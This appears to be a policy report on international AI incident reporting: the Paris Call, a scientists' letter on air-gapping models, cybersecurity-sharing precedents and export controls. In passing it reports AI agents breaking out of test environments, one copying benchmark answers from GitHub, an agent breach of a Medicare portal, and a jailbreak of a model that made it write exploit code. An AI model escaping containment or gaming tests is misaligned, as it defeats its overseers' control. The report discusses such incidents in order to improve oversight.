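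In 2018 Macron launched another Paris Call, on trust and security in cyberspace. About 80 states and several hundred companies eventually signed it, along with civil society groups. The United States stayed out at first and joined in 2021, so its absence this time may not be permanent. But the earlier call set out broad principles and required little of the governments that joined.

Signing together lets governments and developers hold each other to their commitments. Norway can remind OpenAI that it promised to disclose known risks, and OpenAI can ask whether Norway has set up its whistleblower channel. But a joint text can include only what the most reluctant signatory will accept, which probably explains some of the qualifications in the developers' commitments.

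### What the public repository would hold

The signatories suggest including red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results in the repository. According to Global News, a standard format should make it easier to compare models than it is with the cryptic warnings that companies often issue about their own products.

An entry on hacking, for example, might give the benchmark, the number of attempts, the limit on text and the score, but leave out any working attack. It would have to include these settings because the institutes' 2024 pilot showed how much they can change a score.

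The restriction to non-sensitive findings could also make the repository misleading. Evaluators can safely publish a finding that a model gives no useful help with biological weapons, but a finding that it does help is sensitive, at least in its details. Reassuring results would therefore be more likely to appear than alarming ones, unless evaluators also recorded the tests whose results they withheld.

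Nobody has yet said publicly who would host the repository, when it would open or who would decide what counts as sensitive. NAAIMES is an obvious candidate, since the signatories recognise its role in making results comparable, but its members have not agreed on how much of a test to publish.

None of the four kinds of material is an incident report. The scientists had asked for a public record of exactly those.

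### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries published an open letter on AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell were among them. By 19 October the list had 499 signatures, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek-language report. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations:

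1. Organisations that build, test or deploy such models should disconnect them from outside networks by default, which engineers call air-gapping.
2. Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise safer ways of giving models more access, and to keep a record of containment failures.
3. Developers must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, and the reports should eventually become public.

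The recommendations depend on one another. An agent without internet access can't do much of the work companies want, so few developers would accept permanent air-gapping. The body would work out when it is safe to connect a model, and would learn from reported failures which methods don't work.

Many of the failures so far have been basic. InfoCom reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems, because a testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the limits of a test environment and copied the answers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to the Arabic-language news site Arab48, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who signed the letter, said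 simple measures such as isolating test environments and giving systems fewer permissions could have prevented some of the breaches.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential threat. He may be right, but this is a weak argument against a registry, because aviation investigators routinely study engineering failures. Walsh compared the proposed body to the study of air accidents and said countries could report to it without all adopting the same regulations.

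### Two ways to handle an incident

| | Paris Call | Scientists' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Nine governments and nine companies on 10 November 2026; open to others | Not specified; governments and experts would help design the body |
| Powers | No permanent body; signatories may explore a mechanism | Set containment standards and keep a registry |
| Events covered | Serious cyber and control incidents, and early signs of serious harm | Containment failures |
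| Duty to report | Voluntary, with no deadline | Compulsory, if governments pass the laws |
| Publicity | Non-sensitive test findings public; no promise to publish incidents | Incidents eventually public |

The Call covers more kinds of event than the scientists' registry. In late November a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The government is treating the attack as AI-enabled, though it does not know who was responsible. The Call's wording on serious cyber incidents would cover this attack, but the registry would leave it out if criminals were using an ordinary AI product, because no developer's containment would have failed.

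The Medicare breach is harder to classify. The agent had apparently been free to search the internet for statistics, so it did not escape from a sealed environment. The breach would belong in the registry only if "containment" includes the limits on what a connected agent may do. Arab48's account of the letter suggests that the term does include them.

The Paris signatories would publish what evaluators found before anything went wrong but might keep incidents among themselves, while the scientists would publish incidents and do not discuss test results. Victims and researchers would gain more from published incidents, but a report can also show attackers an unrepaired weakness. The scientists' letter says "eventually", which allows for a delay, and the body would have to decide how long. Aviation's 30-day deadline for a preliminary report would be a reasonable starting point.

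The scientists want reporting to be compulsory, but their letter cannot make it so, and NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* notes that the Trump administration opposes binding rules that could hinder innovation. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters a few days before the letter that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Countries that want the body could require reporting to it in their own laws. Australia, for example, could require developers to send the international registry a copy of each report they make under its planned 2027 law.

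Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a middle option, an international "technology stability board" that would include incident reporting (Nichols 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). He raised the idea with his G7 counterparts in September.

### The enforcement problem

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, Stanciuc reports, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the contents, but he thinks the Call will never work without regulators to follow it up, because the industry's voluntary promises have not worked before. BetaKit questions how effective the Call can be without the two countries that lead the field. Libnanews'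 *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions.

The best reply to these critics is that the declaration builds on existing frameworks and networks, so its signatories don't have to negotiate a founding treaty or hire a secretariat. They can start with test methods that NAAIMES has already agreed on and with the alert arrangements of national cybersecurity agencies. This answers the complaint about speed better than the one about enforcement, because neither NAAIMES nor the Hiroshima process can compel a company to do anything.

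The declaration's one route to enforcement is its signatories' commitment to ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, those standards include the AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce with fines. In a country with no AI law, the commitment may require almost nothing. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, so at least one signatory does not seem to expect the Call to lead to uniform rules.

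### Britain's plans for the G20

The most visible follow-up has come from Britain, which chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in;
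- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three closely resemble the Paris commitments. The G20 has a much wider membership, including the United States, China, India and Russia, but it works by consensus. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's plan with Trump's statement in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The compact will therefore probably have to be weaker than the Paris text or go ahead without the United States.

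Britain has also not adopted the reporting duty it is proposing to other countries. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), it will seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not require a report from the developer whose agent caused the damage. The government can argue that a British law would reach few frontier developers because most are American, but other governments may still take its proposal less seriously.

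The Financial Stability Board is an encouraging precedent. G20 leaders set it up in London in April 2009, when Britain last chaired the group, and it later designed the common incident form for banks. It needed no treaty, and both the United States and China joined. But the G20 countries were then in a financial crisis that had hurt all of them, and no AI incident has yet caused damage on that scale.

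The leaders' summit in Manchester is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham accepts the world can't wait that long. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20's Miami summit in December. If the standards include a common incident report, the nine governments that signed in Paris could start using it without waiting for the rest of the G20.

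## Where security interests stop the sharing

An incident report that helps defenders can also help attackers. People who defend computer networks have dealt with this problem for decades. They warn one another across borders every day, sometimes between hostile countries, and governments have interrupted this sharing several times, citing security.

### How network defenders share warnings

In November 1988 an American graduate student released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. Administrators at different sites were fighting the same program but often did not know whom to call. In 1990 a group of response teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a private association that now has several hundred member teams from governments, companies and universities around the world. A new team needs sponsorship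 from existing members, which gives the others some reason to trust it.

FIRST maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the sender of a warning uses to limit who may see it. Recipients keep a red message to themselves. They may pass an amber one to colleagues and clients who need it, and a green one to other defenders but not to the public. The labels have no legal force, but a team that ignores them will probably stop receiving warnings.

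Defenders also need a common name for each flaw. Before 1999, two security products could list the same flaw under different names, which made matches hard to spot. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) gives each publicly known flaw one number. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a flaw in Log4j, a free component built into a huge number of products. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs the list with money from the US government, and hundreds of companies and agencies, some of them Chinese, assign the numbers. An entry briefly describes the flaw and usually appears once a fix exists. A bank in New York and one in Shanghai can therefore tell that they are worried about the same flaw without revealing anything about their own systems.

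### When governments stepped in

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, which barred anyone from sending it American technology without a licence. The technical details that FIRST's members exchange might count as exports, so FIRST suspended Huawei that September, citing the export rules rather than any misconduct by Huawei's security team. That team repairs flaws in telephone networks in many countries, including some American allies, so the suspension also affected defenders outside China.

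American companies had a similar worry about standards committees, and some of their engineers held back in meetings that Huawei attended. In June 2020 the Commerce Department let them share technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence, because it feared the United States was losing influence. The exemption is one reason American and Chinese engineers can still sit together on committees like SC 42.

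FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. The case was strong, since Russian state hackers were attacking Ukrainian networks and a Russian member might have told the hackers what defenders had noticed. But Russian teams also deal with ordinary criminals who attack other countries, and the forum lost a channel for warnings about those attacks.

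Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. It also bars researchers from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In November 2021, an Alibaba engineer followed normal research practice by reporting the Log4j flaw to the software's American maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it.

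Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the ministry passes reports to bodies connected with China's intelligence service. Intelligence services can use unrepaired flaws in attacks, so foreign companies have reason to fear that reporting a flaw in good faith will help an attacker. European security specialists raised a milder version of this objection to an EU law. Since September 2026, that law has required manufacturers to report flaws within 24 hours, but only those that attackers are already using.

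The same suspicion could affect AI incident reports, because one of the two American agencies that receive them, the National Security Agency, breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. A Chinese or even a French victim might hesitate to let a developer send the agency a full description of how an AI agent got into its network.

### The export rule that caught the defenders

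The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 governments, including the United States and Russia but not China, to coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", after companies had sold spying tools to governments that used them against dissidents. The members defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections to extract data or change how a program runs.

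The controls covered the systems that create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone often proves it to the manufacturer by sending a working demonstration and an explanation of how to build one. On a literal reading, that explanation was technology for developing intrusion software, so emailing it abroad could require a licence.

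In 2015 legal complications from the controls led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers hand the flaws they find to the manufacturers. That May the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to carry out the controls. Security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the department dropped the draft and went back to the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The United States published its revised rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision.

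The 2017 exemption depends on why people exchange the information, because an attack and a warning can have the same technical content. An exporter could falsely claim a defensive purpose, but officials can check whether the recipient makes the affected product or is dealing with an incident. An AI rule could use the same test.

CVE, which defenders everywhere relied on, nearly stopped in 2025 because it depended on US government funding that was about to lapse, not because of a dispute between rivals. On 15 April MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. The American cybersecurity agency extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. Some members of the CVE board then announced a foundation to run the list independently, and the EU opened its own vulnerability database in May.

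### What each AI task would reveal

A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has to ask about the steps where amateurs usually fail, so the test also lists those steps. Criminals can learn from a high score which model to use, and foreign spies can learn which one to steal. Even methods that look harmless can help a competitor. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which improves models' scores on many tasks and is now in the system prompts of some reasoning models. The written guidance from NAAIMES, the network of testing institutes, avoids most of this material because it leaves out red-teaming and human uplift studies.

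*Compute data.* Suppose a Chinese company declared a training run like the invented one, with 5.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days. Anyone could work out that it had used the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H100s, which it could not have bought directly without an American licence. The declaration could lead to a smuggling investigation. For an American company, the breakdown by training stage would be more sensitive than the number of chips.

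An incident report can reveal security weaknesses at both the breached organization and the AI company. A report on the Medicare breach would describe the portal's weakness, which would be dangerous to publish before it was fixed. It would also show how long OpenAI took to notice its agent's activity, which would interest an attacker who had stolen access to the company's systems.

### What rivals could work on together

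Bucknall and colleagues ask which areas of technical AI safety the United States and China could work on together with the least risk. They judge each area by four dangers. Joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere or help the rival more than one's own side. It might also expose secrets unrelated to AI, such as weaknesses in a power grid, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

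| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

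Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. They do not rank the areas within each pair or advise against the harder ones. Protocols are the easiest area because they record what everyone already knows. Common definitions of an AI incident and of training compute would fall under protocols. Methods for confirming how much compute a developer used fall under verification. These methods are unlikely to make models more capable, but an inspector in a data centre could learn about its security systems.

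The ratings are the team's own judgements and apply more to research and drafting than to exchanging real data. Countries reveal almost nothing by agreeing on an incident form, but a completed form exposes the victim's weaknesses. Two countries can also develop a compute meter together without disclosing how many chips either has, but using it on each other's data centres would reveal those numbers. The paper also leaves out the benefits of cooperation, and a moderately risky exchange about agents that attack networks could be worth more than a safe one about terminology.

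Academic research supports some optimism. China has been the most common foreign partner for American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to the same paper. Governments have also shared safety technology with an enemy when it was simple enough. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The designs did not reveal how the weapons worked.

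### Testing institutes become security agencies

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to develop practices for improving the security of AI systems, according to NIST. That autumn CAISI published an evaluation judging models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones.

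Closer ties to security agencies give testers access to people who know how real attacks work, which probably improves their tests. But those people may have to keep the results secret. An institute that also publishes assessments of a rival's products will find it harder to persuade that rival to accept its measurements.

The British institute depends on American goodwill to test American models before their release. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting the institute test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release about a week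 earlier.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that the institute would not get the next models from either company. According to press reports, the White House had asked the companies to wait until American officials had finished their review. The institute said in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had not singled Britain out.

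The request did not last, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (12 October 2026). That month, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also warned that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain's access rests on voluntary agreements with the developers, and it lost some of that access for weeks despite being a close US ally with one of the best-funded testing institutes in the world. This suggests that smaller members of NAAIMES could lose theirs more easily.

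### Two models switched off for foreigners

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

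The order followed a safety report that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also added a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models were available again the next day.

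British testers had spent weeks on Fable 5 before its release, with American officials and private organisations. Anthropic's account mentions no exception for foreign government testers, so an order like this could stop an institute in the middle of an evaluation. It could also discourage researchers from telling governments about ways round a model's safeguards, since Amazon's report led to an outage of almost three weeks.

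A shared way to grade such findings would help. FIRST already maintains a 0-to-10 scoring system for ordinary software flaws, and Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. The US government could still act despite a low score, and the companies writing the scale have a reason to keep scores low.

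The settlement also covered the reporting of future problems. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity to the US government and work with it on protocols for future models. No other government received a similar promise. The department can restore the restrictions if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Some European lawmakers called this US power a "kill switch" and a reason to build European models.

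### Counting chips for export control

On 16 November 2026, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Linked data centres count together.

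That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 35% of peak speed for a year, they would perform about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, slightly less than the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites, though splitting a training run this way is slow and difficult.

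The rule also requires licences for the most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department thinks present a high risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company that began in Singapore, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has led much of the joint testing in NAAIMES, so the United States relies on its measurements of AI models while treating chip shipments there as suspect.

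Data centre operators and exporters now have to find out who owns their customers and how much computing power those customers get. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there must disclose their chip imports and electricity use. These are some of the records that compute accounting would need, but governments are collecting them to enforce a restriction on China. Beijing would have good reason to suspect that a shared compute standard was another way to find smuggled chips.

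*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the aim is to stop companies getting round existing restrictions. According to the rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also leads the American side of the AI incident talks, so his Chinese counterparts are discussing safety with a department that has just tightened the controls. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary of the Shenzhen meeting promised more cooperation on AI. The two governments seem able to keep talking about incidents during a dispute over chips, at least while both presidents want to.

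### What each design gives up

Older agreements dealt with security mostly by excluding sensitive subjects. The 1986 nuclear convention does not require notice of weapons accidents, and aviation's investigation rules exclude state aircraft. Such exclusions are harder to draw for AI, because the same model may write a company's software and search for flaws in an enemy's network. Institutions can instead limit what they share about each model.

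Institutes could share methods but not results, agreeing on how to run and report a hacking test while each kept its own tasks secret. This approach has the lowest risk in Bucknall and colleagues' ratings, and NAAIMES mostly works this way already. However, the institutes' scores would not be comparable, since a lower score might only mean that one institute's tasks were harder. Two institutes could also run the same harmless public benchmark on the same open-weight model. Matching scores would show that their procedures agree, but not that their secret tasks are equally difficult.

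A secure enclave could allow more sharing. It is a sealed computing environment that would run the developer's model on the tester's questions and release only the score, so the tester would not see the model's weights and the developer would not see the questions. Bucknall and colleagues note that early prototypes exist. But both sides would have to trust the hardware, and China might not trust a chip designed in the United States.

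A registry could use tiers of confidentiality, adapted from the Traffic Light Protocol. For an incident like the Medicare breach, the public would see the date and type of event, testing institutes would also see the technique, and only Australia would see the logs. Rivals would usually see only what the public sees. Officials also tend to choose the stricter label, because nobody blames them for excessive caution. Putting an expiry date on each label would help. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

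Another option is to give everyone the same limited detail. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. Developers could similarly publish training compute in broad bands. For a 90-day run like the invented one, a band from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could mean anything from about 3,700 to 37,000 chips. The band would reveal much less about a company's hardware, but regulators could not tell whether a model was just over a threshold or nearly ten times above it. Such limits also do not guarantee a lasting agreement, as the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

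Developers could send incident reports to a neutral host that removes names before passing on the lessons, as NASA does for pilots. Thousands of pilots file similar reports, so it is hard to tell who filed any one of them. But only a handful of companies run agents able to break into government servers, so readers could often guess which one was responsible. Removing the name also makes it harder for a victim to ask the developer for logs, so the host would need a separate way to put the two in touch.

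Finding a neutral host is difficult too. FIRST had to consider American export law when it dealt with Huawei, and CVE depends on American funding. A host in Geneva with contributions from several governments would depend less on the United States, but it would still need permission to receive technical details from American companies and show them to Chinese experts. Governments could give that permission in advance by copying the Wassenaar exemption, so that export controls on AI models do not apply to authorised safety testing or to exchanges about a live incident. Intelligence services would try to exploit the exemption, so governments would probably limit it to named institutes and require records of what they received.
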